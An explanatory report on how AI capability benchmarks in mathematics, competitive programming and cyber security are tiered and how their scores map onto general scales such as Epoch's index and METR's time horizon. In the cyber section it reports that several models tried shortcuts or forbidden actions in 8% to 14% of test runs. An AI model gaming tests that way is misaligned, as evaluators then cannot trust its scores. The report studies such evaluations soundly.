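On 1 September, two days before Astra's launch, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reported results on problems that nobody had solved. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems that were open in August 2026. He chose those that seemed most difficult and interesting, and required that a solution to any of them merit a paper in a high-level journal. By his rough estimate, AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard.

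FrontierMath Erdős removes the two weaknesses that Matolcsi and the mathematicians had found in the tiers. A system can't guess a numerical answer, because it has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. There is also no answer key that could be wrong, although a problem could still be mistranslated into Lean. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with no internet access and limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

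GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. It found a counterexample to one conjecture for $218 and proved another for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. A difference of two problems is weak evidence by itself that Astra is better than any one of the other models. Repeated attempts make luck a less likely explanation, since Astra solved the first problem in all six of its attempts and the second in all four. Each of the ten solutions cost less than $300.

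Outside the official test, with larger budgets and varying set-ups, Astra solved three more problems. Each solution cost more than the official limit allowed, from $363 to $1,384. So whether Astra could solve two problems or five depended on the budget, much as o3's score had depended on how OpenAI ran it. The extra attempts brought the total cost to over $220,000, but 172 attempts at the other problems all failed.

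The contrast between 97.6% and 3% shows how much harder problems can be than those in Tier 4. Epoch AI calls the tier research-level mathematics, which is probably accurate in terms of the knowledge and time the problems require. But someone had to know the answer to every Tier 4 problem before it could enter the benchmark, whereas mathematicians have not yet solved the Erdős problems. A model could therefore get a perfect score on Tier 4 and still fail nearly all the Erdős problems, even though the label "research-level" covers both.

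Part of the contrast comes from the format, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. When an OpenAI model settled another well-known Erdős conjecture, its proof in ordinary mathematical language was 18 pages long. A later Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof used. Astra may have found correct ideas for some problems but used up its budget before it could write them out in full. The two scores come from different problems, answer formats and budgets, so they don't show on their own how much harder the mathematics was.

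By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, or 25%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. No model that Epoch AI had tested could have learned those proofs in training, since the latest published training cutoff was June. The rise from 3% to 25% in two months resembles o3's on the original FrontierMath and has the same weakness as a measure of progress. The 3% comes from one attempt per problem under a fixed budget, while the 25% counts every solution by anyone, at any cost. Epoch AI doesn't treat the 25% as a score.

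## Tiers in programming contests and cyber security tests

FrontierMath bases its tiers on expert estimates of difficulty, whereas the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro uses contest results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, bases its cyber security tiers on the experience a person would need to complete the tasks. In both programming and cyber security, models went from solving no top-tier tasks to solving a substantial share of them within about a year.

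### How contest ratings define the tiers

LiveCodeBench Pro began with 584 problems from Codeforces, a contest website, and from the leading student competitions. Zheng and colleagues collected the problems while the contests were running, before any solutions appeared online, so leaked answers are less of a worry than on GAIA. Codeforces puts people and problems on a single scale, using the Elo system known from chess:

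chance of solving a problem = 1 / (1 + 10^((problem rating − contestant rating) / 400))

This is the Rasch model in different units. A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, and one logistic unit equals about 174 points.

A world-class contestant can typically solve an easy problem, rated up to 2,000, in about 15 minutes. Medium problems, rated up to 3,000, require contestants to combine several known algorithms with less obvious reasoning. More than 99.9% of participants fail to solve hard problems, which are rated above 3,000. The hard tier has no upper limit, so its problems can vary greatly in difficulty. A contestant rated 2,900 would solve about 36% of problems rated just above 3,000 but only 3% of those rated 3,500.

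### What the launch scores showed

At the launch in June 2025, when every model failed the whole hard tier, these four had the highest ratings.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (high) | 83.1% | 53.5% | 0% | 2,116 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.4% | 25.4% | 0% | 1,992 |
| o3-mini | 77.5% | 16.9% | 0% | 1,777 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 56.3% | 9.9% | 0% | 1,442 |

Zheng and colleagues concluded that models owed their success mainly to precise coding and tool use rather than superior reasoning. They compared 125 failed programs by o3-mini with 125 by people of similar rating. The model made 34 more errors than the people did in algorithm logic and 25 fewer in turning an algorithm into code. Models did well on problems where a known template or a systematic derivation was enough, and badly where the solution depended on noticing something new. Most models' ratings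 were below 1,500 on game theory and similar topics.

The scores of zero add little to this argument, because a contestant rated 2,116, like o4-mini, has a 0.6% chance of solving a problem rated just above 3,000. The percentages imply that each of the lower tiers has 71 problems. Given that many problems rated just above 3,000, this contestant would solve fewer than one on average.

However, a single rating describes o4-mini poorly. If the medium problems were spread evenly between 2,000 and 3,000, a person rated 2,116 would solve about 19% of them, but o4-mini solved 53.5%. Its score fell by only about 1.5 logistic units from easy to medium. Another drop of that size would have left it with 21% on the hard tier, but it solved none of those problems. By this calculation, the hard tier was much harder for o4-mini than its scores on the lower tiers would predict. This might be because the hard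 problems require a special kind of insight, or just because some are rated far above 3,000.

Allowing ten attempts per problem raised o4-mini's rating at the medium setting from 1,793 to 2,334, but it still solved none of the hard problems. Zheng and colleagues stopped at three attempts for the high setting, partly because each round cost about $200.

The paper also compared two models with their reasoning versions. Reasoning raised DeepSeek's rating by nearly 1,400 points in combinatorics but helped little with problems that depend on an observation. The paper left open whether this was a permanent limit of the method or whether better reasoning would eventually cross a threshold and bring large gains on those problems too.

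### The hard tier after the launch

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five of the 15 hard problems (33%) in LiveCodeBench Pro's set from the third quarter of 2025. The median expert forecast for 2026 had been 14%. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 hits 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro*, a news item based on a chart from the Forecasting Research Institute, said the result came five years ahead of expert predictions and called it evidence of "genuine leaps in solving seriously complex problems".

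Five successes show that the model could solve some hard problems, since a model with a true solve rate of 2% would almost never solve five out of 15. But the model's true rate is still very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 12% to 62%. The prediction of 14% was too low for the published score, but it is harder to rule out as an estimate of ability, because a model with a true rate of 14% would solve at least five problems about one time in 20. If three such models took the test and people reported only the best result, the chance of a reported score that high would be about one in seven.

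The result also does not require a break in trend. If all 15 problems were rated just above 3,000, solving a third of them would correspond to a rating of about 2,880. If they were rated 3,300, it would correspond to about 3,180. OpenAI's best rating in the launch table rose by 339 points between o3-mini in January 2025 and o4-mini in April. At that pace, it would have reached roughly 3,200 by December. GPT-5.2 did not exceed this trend, although a trend based on two models is crude.

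A later set of results looks less impressive. Wizwand's *Competitive Programming on LiveCodeBench Pro 25Q1*, a page that collects scores on problems from the first quarter of 2025, lists a top entry from March 2026 with scores of 96.6%, 75% and 5.9%, apparently for easy, medium and hard problems. A model that solves one problem out of 17 scores 5.9%. If the hard score arose that way, equally able models tested on two equally difficult sets would differ by at least as much as five of 15 and one of 17 about one time in 16 by chance.

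Another entry on the same page gives some support for steady growth. It scored 45.2% on medium problems and 2.2% on hard ones. On the logistic scale, these scores are about 3.6 units apart, compared with 3.9 for the top entry, so medium and hard scores seem to have risen together. These distances are very rough, because solving one more or one fewer hard problem would change them considerably.

Adding new problems every quarter protects the benchmark from leaks but makes results from different periods harder to compare. Zheng and colleagues saw o4-mini's rating drop from above 2,300 to around 1,900 in the most recent contests they examined. They suspected that contest organisers had begun to choose problems that AI handles badly, to discourage cheating. A tier can therefore become harder for models while its human ratings stay the same. Running old and new models on one fixed set of hard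 problems would separate this effect from changes in ability.

### Cyber tasks graded by experience

In most of AISI's cyber tasks, a model has to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, in a simulated computer system. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) describes a set of 70 tasks in four grades:

| Grade | Experience a person would need | Tasks |
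|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little cyber security | 18 |
| Apprentice | About 1 to 3 years | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Years of experience are easier to understand than a contest rating, but they reflect a judgement about who could do a task, and no formula converts them into a chance of success. The descriptions have also varied. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, equated apprentice level with less than one year of experience. AISI also gives each task an estimated completion time, separate from its grade. It has timed human experts on over a third of its tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest.

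The best models' success rates rose steeply on both the apprentice and the expert tasks. The figures up to 2025 come from the trends report. The 2026 expert result is from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, and the 2026 apprentice result is from UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?*, a trade-press article about that evaluation.

| Date | Apprentice | Expert |
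|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Under 9% | 0% |
| Early 2024 | Just over 10% | 0% |
| 2025 | 50% | First success |
| April 2026 | Over 85% | 73% |

On the apprentice tasks, the best score rose by at least 2.3 logistic units in the two years to late 2025, then by another 1.7 in about six months. If the tasks stayed the same, progress sped up. UC Today reports that GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex performed about as well as Mythos Preview on tasks of this kind, so the faster progress was not due to one model alone.

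The expert tier is harder to interpret. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that 2025 was the first year a model "completed an expert level cyber task". AISI normally ran each task ten times for the trends report. If the tier then had eight tasks, a model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would have had a 55% chance of solving at least one. The first success is therefore very weak evidence of expert skill.

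A success rate of 73% is much stronger evidence, although with only eight tasks, the difference between always solving and always failing a single task is 12.5 points. Scores also depend on the token budget and the scaffolding. For the results in its chart of expert tasks, AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, 20 times as many as for those in its chart of apprentice tasks. Better scaffolding alone raised one model's score on a set of development tasks by nearly ten points, according to the trends report. In a later post, AISI concluded that raising the limits on computation also changes how fast the best models appear to improve.

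A model can also capture a flag without using the skill that the task's grade refers to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models tried shortcuts or forbidden actions in 8% to 14% of their test runs. Evaluators need to read the records of successful runs before counting those runs, especially in a tier with few tasks.

### Average progress and full completions

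Tasks with a single flag test skills in isolation. To test whether models can combine them, AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports ten attempts per model, with up to 100 million tokens each. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, which it did in three of its attempts.

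The average number of steps completed rose by 38%, while the rate of full completion rose from zero to 30%. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) scores attempts on the same network by grouping the 32 steps into nine milestones. As in the arithmetic experiments with language models, how sudden the progress looks depends partly on how much credit the scoring gives for unfinished work.

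Three complete attempts account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so its other seven attempts averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. This comparison slightly favors Opus 4.6, because it leaves out Mythos Preview's three best attempts and none of Opus 4.6's. Still, most of the rise in the average came from the complete attempts.

Steady improvement could have produced these results. In the step model, an average of 16 steps implies a success rate of 95.3% per step, and an average of 22 implies 97.6%. The failure rate per step roughly halved, and the expected share of full completions rose from 22% to 46%. Both AI models finished less often than these shares predict, perhaps because the later steps are harder or because attempts ran out of tokens. But zero and three completions out of ten could both happen by chance, so the first completion did not require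 a new ability.

The number of completions is also weak evidence of a difference between the models. If both were equally likely to finish, all three successes in the 20 attempts would have been Mythos Preview's about one time in ten. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten attempts, up from three. If the two versions were equally able, an increase at least this large would occur about 18% of the time. The newer version also finished three of ten attempts on a second network that no model had completed before, which makes a real improvement more likely.

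That second network, a simulated industrial control system called "Cooling Tower", shows that a score of zero can be misleading. The earlier version of Mythos Preview had failed to complete it, but AISI noted that the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. Its failure showed nothing about its skill with industrial systems because it never reached the part meant to test that.

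Models with similar scores on isolated tasks may not get equally far through a network. GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, matched Opus 4.6 in all four difficulty tiers of isolated tasks. On "The Last Ones", it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, getting only as far on average as the older Opus 4.5. AISI could not tell from this whether it stalled because the next step required too much cyber security skill or because it could not sustain a long plan. Evaluators can distinguish between these explanations by letting models start directly at a difficult stage. For the trends report, AISI did this with the first three of nine flags on one of its networks. Models still rarely solved the second and third, so the difficulty of those stages did not come from accumulated errors.

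Any limit found this way also depends on the token budget, so a model that never finishes with 100 million tokens might finish with more. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's study of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, found that multiplying the token budget by a given factor added roughly the same amount of progress each time, with no plateau.

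### From test results to safety thresholds

Some developers have safety policies that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two such levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. In cyber security, High includes the ability to automate entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets. The developer has to decide which tests measure that ability and what score is high enough to act on.

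Low tiers are useful for ruling out a capability. A model that fails most apprentice tasks, even with a good scaffold and a large budget, is unlikely to carry out a whole operation against a defended network. Success on a high tier does not prove that a model could carry one out. AISI's networks have no active defenders, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks after gaining access, and could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

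Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an outside evaluation of OpenAI's model, shows why the wording of a threshold matters. Irregular measured a sharp increase in cyber capability and judged that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. But the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets, and it scored 52% on evasion, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results could justify action under a policy that refers to weakly defended systems, but would not under one that requires success against the hardest targets.

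When a tier has few tasks, a model can easily be misjudged in either direction. Suppose a policy requires stronger safeguards once a model solves at least four of eight expert tasks. A model with a true solve rate of 30% would trigger the rule by luck 19% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% would fail to trigger it 17% of the time. Lowering the threshold to three tasks would cut missed triggers to 5% but raise false triggers to 45%. With 40 tasks and a threshold of 20, false triggers would be under 1% and missed triggers about 7%. These figures assume one attempt per task and tasks that represent the skill fairly. Adding more tasks would not correct for an unrepresentative selection.

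A false alarm can delay a useful model and keep it from people who would use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. It also takes staff time, and a developer that has raised several false alarms may take the next alarm less seriously. But the developer can usually correct the mistake by testing further and lifting the restrictions.

Missing a real gain can be much harder to undo. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, others can copy them and remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Even when a developer keeps control of its model, defenders lose time. AISI found that downloadable models trailed the best closed ones in cyber security by four to seven months. If evaluators needed three months to recognise a gain in a closed model, defenders could lose most of their time to prepare before similar capabilities became freely available.

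This difference in consequences is a good reason to impose temporary restrictions and run further tests after a few top-tier successes, even though they are too few to establish a capability jump. The further tests have to be harder than the original ones. By May 2026, the best models solved nearly all of AISI's longest single tasks even with a small token budget, and AISI could not tell whether the latest gains were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. It is now developing networks with active defences, which should again show differences between the strongest models.

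## Whether a jump in one tier shows up on combined scales

Two measures use a scale with no upper limit instead of tiers, so the best models should not outgrow them as they outgrew AISI's single cyber tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines scores on many benchmarks into one number per model. The time horizon, from the research organisation METR, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. If a fast rise on one tier reflects a general break in trend, both measures should start rising faster at about the same time.

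### How the index links benchmarks

The index uses the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which treats each benchmark as a single item with partial credit. FrontierMath Tier 4 is therefore one item, and Tiers 1 to 3 together are another. The method then applies the logistic model with a separate discrimination for each benchmark, which Epoch AI calls the slope.

Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks together. Suppose model A scores 50% on an old test, model B scores 88% on the old test and 12% on a new one, and model C scores 50% on the new one. If both tests have a slope of 1, B is two units above A and C is two units above B. This puts C four units above A, although A and C have no test in common.

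Epoch AI estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together, using only the scores. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the calculation makes no assumptions about release dates or compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These units are arbitrary, so only differences between models are meaningful.

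A benchmark's slope determines how sudden steady progress looks on it. The table uses two of Epoch AI's examples, which have the same estimated difficulty, and assumes that capability grows by 14 points a year.

| Benchmark | Slope | Index points from a score of 20% to 80% | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML (machine-learning code) | 0.08 | About 35 | 2.5 years |
| ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) | 0.21 | About 13 | 11 months |

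The same models, improving at the same rate, might appear to jump if judged only by their ARC-AGI scores and to progress slowly if judged only by their WeirdML scores.

### When the index sped up

In one of its tests for a break in trend, Epoch AI looked for a single breakpoint and found that the pace of improvement nearly doubled in April 2024. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before that date and about 15 a year afterwards. The data go back to December 2021, but estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. Epoch AI also notes that using a single breakpoint is a simplification, since a real acceleration might be more continuous.

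In its later comparison of fitted curves, from April 2026, Epoch AI considered more kinds of curve. Besides a straight line and a line that could bend once, it tried several curves that steepen continuously and a pair of separate lines for reasoning models and other models. It judged them mainly by how well they predicted the next six months. Because frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is, Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, one of which filled in the days between releases, and reached much the same conclusions with each.

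The pair of lines gave the best predictions on the three measures where progress had sped up. Reasoning models started with a one-off gain and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several of the steepening curves did nearly as well, so the data do not show whether the change was abrupt or gradual. Epoch AI says its method for judging which curves were close to the best is approximate and not a formal statistical test.

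In an update with data from September 2026, the best reasoning models gained 14 points a year and the others 6. We calculate from Epoch AI's fitted lines that the new line began about 4.7 points above the old one in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. That initial gain equals about nine months of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts counted a jump as a moderate discontinuity only if it equaled at least ten years of progress at the previous rate.

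It is less clear that reasoning models caused all of it. The best models without reasoning gained only 0.3 points in the year between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus (February 2024), then 11 points in the year between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4.5. The 6 points a year is therefore an average of a flat year and a fast one. The fast year began before any reasoning model came out, which would fit the April date. But GPT-4 may have been so far ahead of other models that competitors needed a year to catch up, in which case the first year looks flat partly because of where the series starts.

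The April date could also come from the shape of the curve. A line that can bend but cannot step upwards has to bend early to make up for a step. Epoch AI's two lines, if extended, cross in about February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model. A break in September could therefore look like one in the spring.

### FrontierMath Tier 4 beside the index

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from about 5% in July 2025 to saturation about 14 months later. Epoch AI corrected the problem set during that time, but the correction should not have caused a jump in the index. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains that Epoch rescales scores on the old version to allow for faulty problems, which turns 5% into about 8%. If a model has scores on both versions, only the new score counts.

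Two models give a rough estimate of how steeply Tier 4 scores rise with the index. GPT-5 Pro has an index value of 150.3 and scored 19.5% on the corrected problems, while Claude Fable 5 has 162.5 and scored 87.8%. These figures imply a slope of about 0.28, steeper than ARC-AGI's. At that slope, an index gain of 14 points a year would raise a score from 8% to about 90% in 14 months. Steady general progress would be enough to produce nearly all of the rise on Tier 4.

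A slope calculated from two models always fits those two, so a useful test compares its predictions with other models' scores. The GPT-5.5 result comes from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, and the GPT-5.6 Sol result is OpenAI's own.

| Model | Index | Tier 4 predicted | Tier 4 actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 63% | 39% |
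| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 71% | About 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 83% | 83% |

The prediction works well for the two OpenAI models and badly for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

The comparison is partly circular, because both parts of FrontierMath are in the index. They are a small part of its 59 benchmarks, but a model needs only four usable scores to be included, and benchmarks that separate models well have more influence on the result. Refitting the index without FrontierMath would remove this circularity, and it should be feasible because Epoch AI says readers can design their own variants with an online tool.

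Because the index includes Tier 4 scores, however, a general jump across benchmarks is easier to detect. A sudden rise on Tier 4 raises the index, so if the index still follows its trend line, the other benchmarks cannot have jumped by much.

Tier 4 also now has little influence on the newest models' index values. Near the middle of the range, solving one more of the 41 problems corresponds to about 0.35 index points. Going from 39 to 40 corresponds to about 2.6 points, or more than two months of progress, so one lucky answer can greatly change the index value that a Tier 4 score corresponds to. Placing these models on the index therefore depends on benchmarks that they still fail.

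### METR's time horizon

METR measures difficulty by how long skilled people need for a task. It gives an AI model many tasks of different lengths, mostly in software, and fits a logistic curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(slope × (log₂ task length − log₂ horizon)))

The horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%. A model with a one-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 would complete 77% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks, 23% of four-hour tasks and 8% of 16-hour tasks. The task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time would be about a fifth of its horizon, within the range Kwa and colleagues found.

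A four-hour horizon means that a model succeeds on about half of the tasks in METR's collection that take people four hours. The model may still be unable to do other four-hour jobs, and the horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works.

Epoch AI infers difficulty from AI models' results, so adding new models can shift a benchmark's position on the index. METR's human completion times stay fixed, but like GAIA's step counts, they may be a poor guide to how hard tasks are for AI models.

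METR reports progress as how long the horizon takes to double, which depends heavily on the period measured. The figures below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026.

| Period starts in | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About 196 days | 4 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The shorter doubling times in later periods are consistent with an acceleration. But a short period contains few record-setting models, so one strong model at the end or one weak one at the start can change the doubling time considerably. When Epoch AI tested the series for a break, it found a 40% acceleration in October 2024, smaller and later than the 90% acceleration it had found on its own index.

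The two scales can be compared roughly. When Epoch AI launched the index, it said that a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon. At that ratio, the horizon would double every 4.3 months if the index rose 14 points a year, and every 10 months if it rose 6. The 4.3-month figure agrees well with METR's 131 days, but this is not independent evidence, because METR's results are also among the 59 benchmarks.

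The time horizon is least reliable for the best models. METR has few very long tasks, and for many of these it relies on estimates of how long people would need. In May 2026, METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours.

The readings become vague because even a full doubling of the horizon makes only a small difference to the results on a handful of tasks. With a slope of 0.6, a model with a 16-hour horizon completes 50% of 16-hour tasks, and one with a 32-hour horizon completes 65%. On ten such tasks, the expected difference would be one or two successes, which chance could easily produce or hide.

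Errors in the human completion times matter just as much. If people needed only half as long for the longest tasks as METR estimates, the horizons of the best models could be too high by up to a factor of two, or three to four months of progress at recent rates. METR's modelling choices have a smaller effect. A correction in March 2026 lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling.

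### Whether the models of 2026 broke the trend again

Both scales support a change of pace in 2024. The more recent rises on FrontierMath Tier 4 and AISI's cyber tasks could reflect a second change. There also appears to be a leap between two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8, released on 28 May 2026, has an index value of 157.7, and Claude Fable 5, released twelve days later, has a value of 162.5. At the usual rate, that gain would take four months.

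Fable 5 raised the overall record by less than a point, though, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had already reached 161.7 in April. Anthropic had been some way behind and caught up. One developer's models can therefore improve sharply without a sudden change in what the best available model can do.

The 13 reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026 all scored within about 2.2 points of Epoch AI's straight line. This is partly because Epoch AI fitted the line to those models, so later models are a better test. By mid-August 2026, no model had beaten Fable 5's record, which was then about two points below the line. In September, Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra at 167, slightly above the line's 165.3.

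However, comparing a model with a straight-line trend can miss moderate jumps. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for early September ran from about 162 to 171, and a model would have had to be almost five months ahead of the trend to score above that range. On a benchmark as steep as Tier 4, a gain of that size could raise a score from 50% to 82%. A moderate jump in general ability could therefore raise top-tier scores sharply and still fall within the index's prediction interval.

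METR's time horizon cannot show whether there was a second general break either, because the break would have to appear in the range where METR's measurements are unreliable. The evidence for a second break is weak, but a modest one could have occurred without showing up on either measure.

### What a single scale can hide

A single number summarizes ability well if models that are better at one thing are usually better at everything else. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.5 are only 1.4 points apart on the index, well within the uncertainty, but they scored 39% and about 75% on the difficult mathematics problems in Tier 4. Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap of about 15 problems out of 41. The index barely reflects this difference, so a model could also make a real jump in one field while its index score rose only slightly.

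The problem is more obvious if we put people on the same scale. Most people do almost perfectly on ARC-AGI's visual puzzles and little better than guessing on GPQA's graduate science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. No single difficulty ranking of the two tests is right for both groups. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may receive low values despite being very capable in their own field.

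One answer is to use a separate index for each field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber security. For mathematics, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index but re-estimates a model's capability from its mathematics scores alone. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well in mathematics as we would expect of a model that scores 160 overall.

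These versions can reveal a one-off jump in one field, so they are well suited to testing whether Tier 4 scores rose because of mathematics alone. If so, the newest models should have higher values in mathematics than overall, and earlier models should not. But the versions cannot show whether mathematics has improved faster than other fields over the years, because Epoch AI fixes the same two models at 130 and 150 in every field, which makes all the fields appear to advance at about the same long-term pace.

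There is some evidence that the acceleration of 2024 was uneven. Epoch AI found it on three measures that concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. Developers can therefore train models in these fields by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and they have made the fields a priority. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent training has not focused on these conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could easily have missed an acceleration there.

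Developers can also train towards particular benchmarks, which would raise the index more than it raises general ability. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of downloadable models do this more aggressively. Private tests offer some protection. For example, Anthropic combined internal and public benchmarks in an index of the same type when it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, according to the summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

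In November 2026, Epoch AI compared the index with its own staff's work by giving six models real tasks from the organisation. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest index values at the time. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none of the six met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. One organisation's tasks are a narrow sample, but the index had no upper limit that could have hidden this shortfall. Its benchmarks do not measure everything that such work requires.
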